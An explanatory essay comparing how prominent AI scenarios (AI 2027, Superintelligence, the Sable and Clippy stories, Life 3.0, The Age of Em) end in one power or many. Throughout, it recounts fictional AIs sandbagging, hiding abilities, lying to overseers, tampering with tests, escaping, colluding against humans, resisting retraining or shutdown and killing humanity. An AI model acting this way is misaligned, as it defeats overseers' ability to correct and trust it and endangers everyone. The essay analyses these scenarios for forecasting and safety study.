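# How prominent AI scenarios end: one power or many

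## One power or many: the question and the scenarios compared

AI scenarios describe step by step, often month by month, how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what would follow. Forecasters, policy institutes, company executives and novelists have written them. The long ones usually stop once it is clear who holds power: a single AI system, a government or coalition that commands the strongest AI, or many competitors, none of which can dominate the rest. *Polarity*, a term from international relations, means the number of independent powers that hold decisive influence at the end of the scenario.

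The best-known recent example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has two endings. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI agents of 2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task. In one ending, the American and Chinese AIs agree on a single successor and humans lose control. In the other, a committee of executives and officials keeps control of the AI. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, instead describes an economy crowded with *ems*, computer emulations of particular human brains. Anyone with the hardware can copy an em or run it faster.

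Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, placed these two works on opposite sides of a divide between scenarios where a single AI ends up controlling everything and scenarios where many AIs of roughly similar strength coexist for a long time. Millidge observed that most discussion until recently assumed a single AI, sometimes without arguing for it. If one AI will control everything, its makers have to get its goals right the first time, and private property survives only if that AI allows it. If there will be many, developers can learn from a bad early system and build a better one, and a developer that finishes a few months late loses market share. The worry then is that competition may favour the AIs that spend the least effort on human welfare.

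### Singletons and multipolar outcomes

The usual term for the one-power case, *singleton*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

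This definition doesn't require an AI. A superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans, but so would a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom's oddest example is a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people live by the code and can catch cheats, joining benefits even those who dislike it, and it can spread to everyone. If it then coordinates behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, although no one is in charge. A treaty can also qualify if its members can monitor one another and none of them gains by cheating or staying out. So a machine dictator and a well-enforced peace between great powers, which most readers would call opposite endings, can both be singletons.

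A singleton can also be internally diverse. Its inhabitants might pursue conflicting goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and a machine singleton might only guarantee security, so that people hardly noticed it from day to day. However, a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. According to Bostrom, every singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. But if a singleton goes wrong, there are no neighbours to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live, as there can be when a single state goes wrong.

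Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. This only weakly supports any particular AI scenario, since "eventually" could mean ten thousand years from now and the scenarios mostly end within a decade or two.

The many-power case is usually defined negatively. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), described a multipolar scenario in *Superintelligence 17* as one where no single agent takes over the world. The entry *Multipolar Scenarios* on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI risk, uses almost the same wording. Read literally, that definition covers both the present day and the period just before a takeover. A *multipolar outcome* is better understood as a lasting state in which several powers exist and none can overrule all the others. The word "lasting" excludes the middle of *AI 2027*,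 where several companies and two governments are still racing.

Even then, the term covers very different worlds. Millidge distinguished an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can help analyze, from a world of countless AIs, for which economics and evolutionary biology are better suited. Grace wrote that *Superintelligence* gives little space to multipolar outcomes, but that this does not reflect a wider consensus that they are unlikely. Grace named Hanson as perhaps the most vocal proponent of the view that they are the more likely kind.

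### Takeoff, lead and decisive advantage

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom's book sorts takeoffs by length, as Grace set out in *Superintelligence 6*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length determines who has time to react, and no legislature can respond to a takeoff that is over within days.

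A *lead* is the time by which the front project is ahead of its nearest rival. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variation on the same story also published by the AI Futures Project, puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. Neither figure means much without a takeoff speed, because a three-month lead could decide everything in a takeoff that lasts a week but would hardly matter in one that lasts thirty years.

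A lead matters most when it turns into a *decisive strategic advantage*, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a technology confers this advantage depends on the era, and one that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. A state able to destroy the world may also fall far short of being able to dominate it. An actor can hold a decisive strategic advantage without using it, so a world can contain one and still have no singleton.

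In the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, members of the reading group applied the idea to the United States of 1945. One argued that a handful of atomic bombs, used without moral restraint and quickly replenished, might have been enough to dominate the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed over a few cities. Grace pointed out that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so. This comment is the most useful one for reading AI scenarios because it distinguishes an advantage held by a country from one held by the people who built the bomb.

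The AI itself could also be one of the powers. A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. It need not be hostile, and a mildly misaligned system may never do anything worse than flatter its users. But a capable one that pursues its own goals is no longer a tool of any person or group, so it should be counted as a power.

### Why one count is not enough

*The polarity problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, defines an outcome as unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. This definition suits the paper, which assumes that AIs act on their own and seek power, and so largely leaves humans out. In most scenarios, however, the AIs obey somebody for much of the story, and the reader wants to know whom they obey.

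Whether a world has one power or many can depend on whether we count the AI systems that act, the people or bodies that command them, or the bodies that can enforce rules on everyone. Suppose a thousand identical AIs obey one committee, and nobody on Earth can resist its orders. This world has many AI systems but one commander and one enforcer, so it is multipolar if we count AIs and a singleton by Bostrom's definition. If half of the AIs instead obeyed a rival committee of equal strength, there would still be a thousand AIs, but two commanders and no enforcer.

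*AI 2027* contains a situation similar to both cases. By February 2028, in the more hopeful branch, 400,000 copies of an OpenBrain model think at 75 times human speed under an Oversight Committee of roughly ten to twenty people, half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the President. Within the United States, this resembles the case of the thousand AIs under one committee. But the Chinese company DeepCent runs a model that is nearly as good, and neither government can compel the other. At that point the story has many AIs, two rival powers and no single authority over them, so the question of polarity is still open.

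Counting at the first level is difficult because it is unclear when copies are one agent and when they are many. Half a million copies of Agent-4, the misaligned model in *AI 2027*, share a memory bank and act together. When OpenBrain locks the memory bank, the copies have to send each other messages in English, and isolated copies later contradict one another's lies when researchers question them. The number of copies has not changed, but they now behave like many agents instead of one.

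The same ambiguity weakens an argument for preferring many AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein asked readers to imagine that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single winner then gives humanity one chance in ten, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side, perhaps enough to form a coalition with. This argument assumes that each AI's values are determined independently. A thousand copies of one model would all have the same values, so a world full of them would be about as safe as a world with a single AI.

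### The works and their genres

The works compared here have different purposes. *AI 2027* is a forecast. Its follow-up, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a recommendation. It is built on what Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* described as an arms control deal between the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, each use predictions to argue for a policy. *Advanced AI* (2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, presents five scenarios for policymakers to test their plans against.

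Other scenarios were written as warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included a takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a failure with no single culprit. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is a novel.

| Work | Author and date | Genre | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Forecast | Rival AIs agree on one successor |
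| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Hopeful branch of a forecast | A US committee commands obedient AI |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | AI Futures Project, 2026 | Conditional analysis | Several superhuman AIs contend for control |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Recommendation | A US–China deal holds several companies to a slow pace |
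| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Forecast and advocacy | A US-led coalition wins the race |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei, 2024 | Advocacy | A coalition of democracies keeps the lead |
| *Advanced AI: Possible futures* | Özcan and colleagues, July 2025 | Scenario planning | Ten endings, with power concentrated in some and dispersed in others |
| *The Age of Em* | Hanson, 2016 | Conditional analysis | Ems compete in a crowded economy |
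| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Warning story | One AI escapes and humanity dies |
| *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* | Critch, 2021 | Warning story | Automated companies squeeze humans out |
| *Neuromancer* | Gibson, 1984 | Novel | Two AIs merge |

Genre matters because two works can share an ending but make different claims about it. Suppose that in both, Washington and Beijing hold their AI companies to a slow, verified pace. A forecaster who writes this ending is claiming that the two governments will do this, so evidence that they probably won't counts directly against the forecast. The AI Futures Project claims that they should, and that the idea is plausible enough to aim for. Low odds alone don't refute that, though they do bear on whether the idea is plausible enough. One reader disputed its plausibility in the comments under the announcement,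 objecting that the plan needs political leaders who by 2028 see AI as a race to superintelligence bound up with China, and that it leaves out the possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies. Both objections are about whether anyone could carry out the plan, not whether the deal would be good.

Some parts of a forecast are also stronger than others. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they had no ending in mind, kept asking what would happen next, and threw away many drafts. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the large claims about misalignment and government involvement were what the team thought most likely, but that they had forced themselves to guess the details. He recalled giving the specific goals of the story's AIs perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. Any part of the ending that depends on those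 exact goals can be no more likely than the goals themselves.

The slowdown ending is a weaker claim still, since the team added it afterwards to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned about superintelligence. Its commentary, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, treats the race ending as the only realistic one and finds the slowdown full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

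In a conditional analysis, the author chooses some of the premises to see what follows from them. The 2026 variation on *AI 2027* changed two main things, the size of OpenBrain's lead and Agent-4's willingness to accept being shut down, and kept the original dates to make the effects of those changes easier to see. It can show that closer rivals lead to a different struggle, but it is poor evidence about how close the rivals will be. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web version of the five planning scenarios, goes further. One of its two main variables is whether a single dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI, so the number of leading developers is an assumption made at the start.

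In advocacy, the case for a policy depends on the prediction. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, that China has a clear path to competing for it, and that every month of American lead will therefore matter. A reader who expects the military advantage to be modest or slow to arrive would have to reject most of this case for racing.

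## A single AI takes over

In the simplest path to a single power, one AI system begins to improve quickly, usually by doing AI research itself. It gains a decisive strategic advantage before any rival catches up, then uses that advantage to stop rivals from arising, which makes it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Its makers may still control it at that point, but in most versions they have already lost control.

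Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the fullest argument for these steps. Chapter 5 is about whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future, and chapter 6 is about what a superintelligence in that position could do.

### The lead and the climb

Bostrom made the argument in words, but it comes down to comparing two lengths of time. Let *L* be the lead, and let *D* be the time the leader needs to climb from ordinary superiority, where it has the best AI but others can still resist it, to a level from which it could dominate anyone who hasn't yet made the same climb. The leader can become a singleton if

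*L* > *D*

because it then finishes the climb before its nearest rival starts.

As an invented example, suppose the leader begins its takeoff three months before its rival. In a fast takeoff that lasts ten days, the leader finishes about eighty days before the rival begins, and has all that time to act. In a slow takeoff that lasts five years, the rival is 57 months into the same 60-month process when the leader finishes. The rival then has nearly everything the leader has, so the leader is still ahead but can't dictate anything.

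*D* is usually shorter than the whole takeoff, which makes the argument stronger than it first looks. In Bostrom's example, a project needs a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, and the leader is six months ahead. The first nine months bring the AI only to the *crossover*, the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and the rest takes three months. Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, because its lead is longer than the three months that decide the race.

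The last part could be so quick because of a feedback loop. Bostrom described the rate at which an AI improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the AI, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the AI is to improve. Past the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. In one illustrative model, human effort alone doubles the AI's capability every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times more capable within 18 months.

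In this model, an AI with a three-month lead is about 12 percent more capable than its rival when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold, the rival has reached only about eight times the crossover level, so the leader is more than a hundred times as capable, though still three months ahead. This result depends on the model's assumption that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, falls as the AI gets smarter. If improvement stayed equally hard throughout, growth driven by the AI's own effort would be exponential, and the ratio between the two AIs' capabilities would stay the same from soon after the crossover. Bostrom offered the model only as an illustration and wrote that nobody yet knows how recalcitrance behaves around human level.

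For realistic values of *L*, Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | First to get it | Months until the other followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
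| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

All six historical leads are longer than a ten-day takeoff, five are longer than the three-month takeoff in Bostrom's example, and none is longer than a five-year takeoff. The leads between AI companies in 2026 are a few months at most, which puts them at the short end of this range. Bostrom concluded from the historical cases that two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would in a slow one, and that either outcome was possible if the takeoff lasted months or years.

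The inequality also treats *L* as fixed, but rivals can shorten it by copying. Espionage and published research helped many of the laggards in the table. Bostrom answered that copying gets harder once the gap is wide, as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead. An AI project might also leak less than a human one, because an AI has no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe. In the discussion under Grace's summary of the chapter, one reader objected that a government that had the leader's code could just run it. Another replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers. Those problems might delay the government by weeks or months, which would matter only if the climb is fast.

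### From advantage to takeover

Bostrom's example of a possibly decisive advantage left unused was the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured using it to launch or threaten a first strike. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international agency control of nuclear technology and denied the great powers a veto over penalties. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted.

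Bostrom listed several things that hold human groups back from taking over and might not hold back an AI. States rarely bet everything on a chance of getting more. They can't be sure a coup or conquest will go as planned, and nuclear war would have been appallingly destructive. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, so everyone has some reason not to start. A single agent doesn't have this problem, though an AI running as many copies would avoid it only if the copies stayed loyal to one another.

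Bostrom's takeover scenario in chapter 6 has four phases. First, researchers build a *seed AI*, one that can improve its own intelligence. Second, the AI becomes better at AI design than they are, and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative while it gathers money, computing power and human helpers. Fourth, once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. It may attack humanity directly or, if nobody can interfere with it, build over the habitat people need to survive.

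Bostrom set this scenario in a world where the AI has no peers yet, and he makes the same assumption in the book's definitions. A *superpower* is an ability, such as strategy, hacking or technology research, in which an AI far exceeds everyone else put together, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. The scenario describes what a lone superintelligence could do to humans. The claim that there will be only one rests entirely on the timing argument.

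The third step, stopping rivals, also requires less than it seems to. One member of Grace's reading group pointed out that a second AI could survive quietly in some niche or leave Earth at high speed, and that finding every such AI would be a huge job. Another replied that the winner needn't find them all. It could let other AIs exist and intervene only when one grew too powerful, and the world would still be a singleton.

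### How four stories remove the rivals

A story has to say what happens to the other AI projects, and the best-known takeover stories give different answers.

In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the AI wins because it is faster. A researcher at a fictional company starts a routine experiment, too small to count under an international reporting rule, and goes out for the evening. Overnight the model makes an unlikely leap in ability, reads old internet stories about an evil AI called Clippy, and comes to think it may be Clippy. It escapes from the company's computers. Lying low for years would give it better odds if nobody has noticed it, but it can't tell whether anybody has, so it moves fast. Within days it is running on about a billion machines.

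Clippy has a rival, LevAIthan, which is bigger at first. A government laboratory built it, using roughly a hundred times as much computing power for training. Its builders split it into many parts, each less capable than a person, and had humans check the messages passing between them, which makes it safe but very slow. LevAIthan recognizes the danger and tells its overseers to shut everything down at once. The managers who read the warning lack the authority to do that, so they order a second run to rule out a false alarm. Clippy destroys the laboratory with hijacked drones before that run finishes. Humanity dies soon afterwards, and Clippy, now secure on Earth, launches the remaining missiles because it can't be certain that the stars are empty.

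Branwen's story depends on a very fast takeoff, but the winning AI hardly needs a lead over its rivals. A more advanced rival loses because its safety checks run at human speed. This gives reason to doubt that the AI that is most advanced when a takeoff starts must win.

The Sable story, which takes up the middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is much slower. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. During the run, Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants by breaking free. It hides its abilities, along with its proof of the then unproved Riemann hypothesis, and waits for Galvanic to release it to customers. It later gets a hidden copy of itself running, but on only 2,000 chips. Sable also has an alignment problem of its own, because it can't make itself much smarter without changing what it wants. It becomes superintelligent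 three years after leaving the laboratory.

Galvanic is only a few months ahead of its competitors. Three years is far more than a few months, so by the inequality Sable should lose, and the plot is largely about how it avoids this. It can't shorten the climb, so it lengthens the lead. It damages other companies' training runs, stirs up scandals and quarrels among their best researchers, and encourages lawsuits against them. If *S* is the delay that the leader inflicts on its rivals, the condition becomes

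*L* + *S* > *D*

and Sable needs an *S* of well over two years.

Sable can't stop every rival project through sabotage alone, because some laboratories keep their computers off the internet. It worries that one of them will produce an equal that would demand "half the winnings" for helping against humanity, or a superintelligence that would destroy Sable. So it causes a pandemic. The survivors need Sable to design their treatments, every country turns its chips over to that work, and many AI researchers are among the dead. Robots fill the empty jobs, but Sable doesn't kill everyone at once because it still needs people to run the mines, power plants and factories.

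At the end, no humans are left, and the superintelligence that Sable became has turned Earth into factories, computers and space probes. Far in the future, the probes meet superintelligences built by aliens. Neither side sees any point in a war, so they inspect each other's minds and agree on a border. Sable's successor rules Earth alone but is one of several powers in the universe.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which a single AI, Sable, takes over, but the only part they predict is the ending, in which everyone dies. In a footnote, they write that they could have told the story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the right time to turn on humanity, and that it would have ended the same way. Someone who expects many AIs therefore still has to answer the book's main argument, even if they reject the story of Sable acting alone.

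Sable also counts as one agent partly because of an invented technical feature. In the book, a *parallel scaling law* lets one mind spread across all 200,000 chips and share what it learns without passing everything on in words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a 40-minute video version changed this. In the video, Sable thinks in ordinary language-model tokens and runs as many separate copies, which is closer to how existing systems work. The video's makers dropped the feature to show that a risky scenario doesn't require a major breakthrough. But the change adds the assumption that thousands of separate copies will keep wanting the same thing and working together.

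In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), rival countries end up hosting the same AI. A company develops this AI, U3, through a loop of self-improvement. People at the company worry that they can't follow U3's reasoning, but competition with other firms and countries is so intense that nobody slows down. U3 secretly takes over the company's systems and spreads to rival nations, which eventually stop counting as separate powers because each depends on a copy of U3. War and biological weapons follow, and the few surviving humans live in confinement.

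Clymer's plot resembles the Spanish conquests discussed in Grace's reading group, in which a few hundred men under Cortés, and later under Pizarro, conquered empires of millions. Other members objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and that large numbers of local rebels fought alongside them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, thought the rebels made it a better comparison. An AI takeover might look from outside like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow in charge once the fighting stops. There would seem to be many powers until quite late in such a war.

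In the fourth story, the prelude to Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), humans stay in command. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. The team acts on the familiar worry that someone less idealistic will do it first if they don't. Other AI projects barely appear in the story beyond that, and none of them gets close. The team uses Prometheus to make money, then to build media and technology businesses, and then to win political influence. According to SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide, Prometheus stages coups against dictators who resist, and a group of companies called the Humanitarian Alliance takes on the role of a global superpower. Most people are better off, especially the poorest.

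At the end of Tegmark's story, a single power governs the planet, and he leaves open what it would do next. The Omega Team's victory depends on Prometheus continuing to obey, which none of the other three stories requires. If Prometheus stopped obeying, the team would be in the same position as Galvanic. Even if it kept obeying, the rest of the world would have to trust a small group that nobody chose.

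All four plots also depend on governments reacting too late. Bostrom expected states to take over any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, provided they saw it coming. The Omega Team works in secret, Branwen's experiment is below the reporting threshold, and investigators who find traces of Sable blame foreign hackers. It is easy to believe that governments would miss a threat for days, but the Sable plot requires them to miss one for years, even if the pandemic distracts everyone for much of that time.

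### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the first step, the quick improvement of a single system, at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. They called this quick improvement "foom", after the sound of something going up in flames.

Hanson objected that most progress comes from many modest innovations, each helpful in a particular area, which people sell, copy or carry to their next job. A project that kept to itself would have to find more of these than the rest of the world combined. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but neither let one village or firm outgrow everybody else. Hanson had worked in AI for nine years and, in remarks that Grace quoted, recalled that he had never seen the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference, and that getting a lot of details right mattered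 more.

Yudkowsky replied that economic history was the wrong guide, because human brains of roughly one design had produced all of it. Better tools help scientists but do not improve their brains, whereas an AI that improves AI is improving the thing that does the improving, so each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more and grows by itself if each sets off slightly more than one. He also cited the difference between humans and chimpanzees, where fairly modest changes to the brain had produced an enormous gap in power. He doubted that AIs with different designs could easily swap parts of their minds, so an improvement found inside one system might stay there.

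Hanson didn't think the feedback was new. People have long used computers to design better computers, and the gains have spread through the industry. Humans also owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to language and culture, which let them pass on what others have learned, so on this reading the comparison is evidence for the importance of sharing.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about both *D* and *L*. If Hanson is right, *D* is long because no short list of discoveries gets an AI to the top, and *L* is short because discoveries leak. If Yudkowsky is right, feedback makes *D* short and incompatible designs keep *L* long. Events since 2008 partly support each of them. Modern AI came mostly from general learning methods applied on a huge scale, with far less hand-built detail than Hanson's account suggests. But those methods spread quickly, and several companies in two countries now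 build similar systems. Yudkowsky's claim about feedback is harder to judge from this record, because it concerns what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting section to Grace's summary, quantified an objection like Hanson's. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Small groups usually sell or license what they invent, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Grace added that a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to hoard it in a bid for power. One commenter found the 10,000-fold requirement too strict, since a takeover might need only a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies, and an AI could steal resources instead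 of earning them. Christiano answered that others could steal too, and that a rich firm would be more likely to lose its assets to a government than to get away with robbing the world.

A leader may also not need to make more progress than the rest of the world combined. If it reads everything its rivals publish and keeps its own results secret, it gets their progress as well as its own, so it can pull ahead while producing only a small share of the world's discoveries. Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a decisive advantage is possible without a sudden jump in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an article for the research group AI Impacts. Kokotajlo conceded that this did not happen in the Industrial Revolution. Power became concentrated in a few leading nations, but never in just one, and they kept one another in check.

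## AI 2027: rival AIs agree on one successor

In the takeover stories so far, one AI ends up alone because it outruns, sabotages or absorbs its rivals. *AI 2027* reaches a single power by agreement instead. An American and a Chinese superintelligence settle their rivalry by designing a *successor AI* called Consensus-1, a new system that replaces them both and carries out their bargain. Consensus-1 appears in both endings. It kills humanity in the race ending, while in the slowdown ending it guards a peace in which most people live well and a very small group holds power.

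Merging two AIs is an old idea in fiction, and *Neuromancer* ends that way. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues add an account of how two rival AIs that don't trust each other could merge without either cheating.

The two endings split in October 2027 over what to do about Agent-4, OpenBrain's best model. It runs as 300,000 copies and makes about a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. OpenBrain trained it to succeed at hard tasks but could check its honesty in only a few areas, so Agent-4 cares about succeeding and treats most rules as a nuisance. Agent-3, the older model that OpenBrain uses to monitor it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work doesn't call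 for it. This evidence doesn't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned, and the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

OpenBrain's alignment researchers describe their worries in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. The government responds by putting its own people on an Oversight Committee with the company's leaders. The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to stop and reassess.

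### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 resumes designing its replacement, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 and not to OpenBrain. The problem of making a successor loyal held Sable back in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, but Agent-4 solves it within weeks. Because its own goals are messy, Agent-4 gives Agent-5 one simple goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later.

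By November, DeepCent is three months behind and China wants to stop. The General Secretary fears that the United States could soon topple the Chinese government, and Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him about misalignment. He offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that America should not stop while it is winning, and the President agrees. The two governments could have made a deal while people still had some control over the AIs.

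Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup by December, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it makes itself useful instead. It becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and arranges for the committee to see reassuring evidence. Only DeepCent-2, the new Chinese model, understands what is going on, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

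Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying AI weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing about the United States. Each military gives its AI more control to keep up with the other. By the end of 2028, the new factories are producing a million robots a month. Both build-ups produce real weapons, but the AIs directing them are already on the same side.

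In 2029 the AIs propose peace. Both countries would give up their old models and run Consensus-1, which is supposed to help America, China and everyone else flourish. America swaps its chips under international monitoring, and China does much the same. Nobody breaks the terms, and the new chips do run Consensus-1. But the inspectors check which AI is running, and the problem is its goals, which it inherited from Agent-5 and DeepCent-2.

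Consensus-1 waits until it is sure of winning. In mid-2030, after its factories have covered much of the planet, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. It then remakes Earth for Agent-4's purposes, with laboratories, data centres and bioengineered creatures who sit in offices approving of the results. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote that this world also has a place for the goals of the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2. They left those goals vague because the details didn't seem important.

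It is odd that Agent-5 bargains, because by mid-2028 it is far beyond the best humans in every field, while DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman at the start of that year. Going by the earlier comparison between a project's lead and the time it needs to climb, Agent-5 might have won outright. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that it is patient towards humans because it would lose only a tiny sliver of the universe by waiting a few years, but could lose everything in a failed grab for power. The same reasoning would make it avoid a war with DeepCent-2, which by then has the backing of a nuclear-armed state. A less patient AI, or one surer of victory, would have less reason to share.

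### The slowdown ending

After the opposite vote, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead because of the switch. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can see how. They try many training methods and read the model's reasoning to see how each one changes it. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which has the goals they intended.

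Meanwhile the President has used the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. Their leaders went along with this because they got a place in the merged project. The merger has left one American contender instead of six and raised OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 percent to 50 percent, against DeepCent's 10 percent.

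China fears it will soon be too far behind to catch up and considers war. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think a deal could be checked, but neither government trusts the checks or wants to be seen giving in, so they agree to nothing. In February, Safer-3 offers the President three options: standing still, racing to crush China or making a deal. He chooses to race.

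By the summer both countries have superintelligences. Safer-4, the American one, suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. The Americans propose a set of tests, and the Chinese have older models run them. DeepCent-2 passes, although it may have tampered with the results.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly makes Safer-4 an offer. It admits it cares nothing for China and wants to pursue its research forever, using resources from space. Safer-4 replies that its training succeeded and that it is working for its American masters. They agree that Safer-4's side will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 doesn't much mind what happens on Earth, and will even let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources.

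Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other, so they design Consensus-1 to enforce their bargain even if someone later orders it to stop or tries to retrain it. They also write a decoy treaty for the public, which uses the same enforcement and appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports all of this truthfully to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, so the Chinese leadership signs a treaty without knowing its real terms.

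Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's AI systems sabotage the crackdown. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow. Other countries join a federal world government called the United Nations, which the United States plainly controls.

The race ending looks much like the slowdown ending from the outside until the killing starts. In both, a trusted AI ends an arms race by proposing a jointly designed successor, and the governments replace their chips. AI 2027 describes the two economies in nearly the same sentences, with AIs managing the change so well that people are glad to lose their jobs. The difference is whether the American AI is aligned. In the slowdown ending it is, but the committee can't be certain, because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. If the committee had made a mistake in 2027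 that left Safer-4 misaligned, it would still have seen the same good news in 2028 and signed the same treaty.

### How the chip replacement works

The AIs have reason to prefer a bargain to a war. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Safer-4 would win a war five times out of six, and that the fighting would destroy a tenth of the resources at stake. On average, Safer-4 would get 75 percent of the original resources and DeepCent-2 would get 15 percent. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives Safer-4 between 75 and 85 percent and DeepCent-2 the rest.

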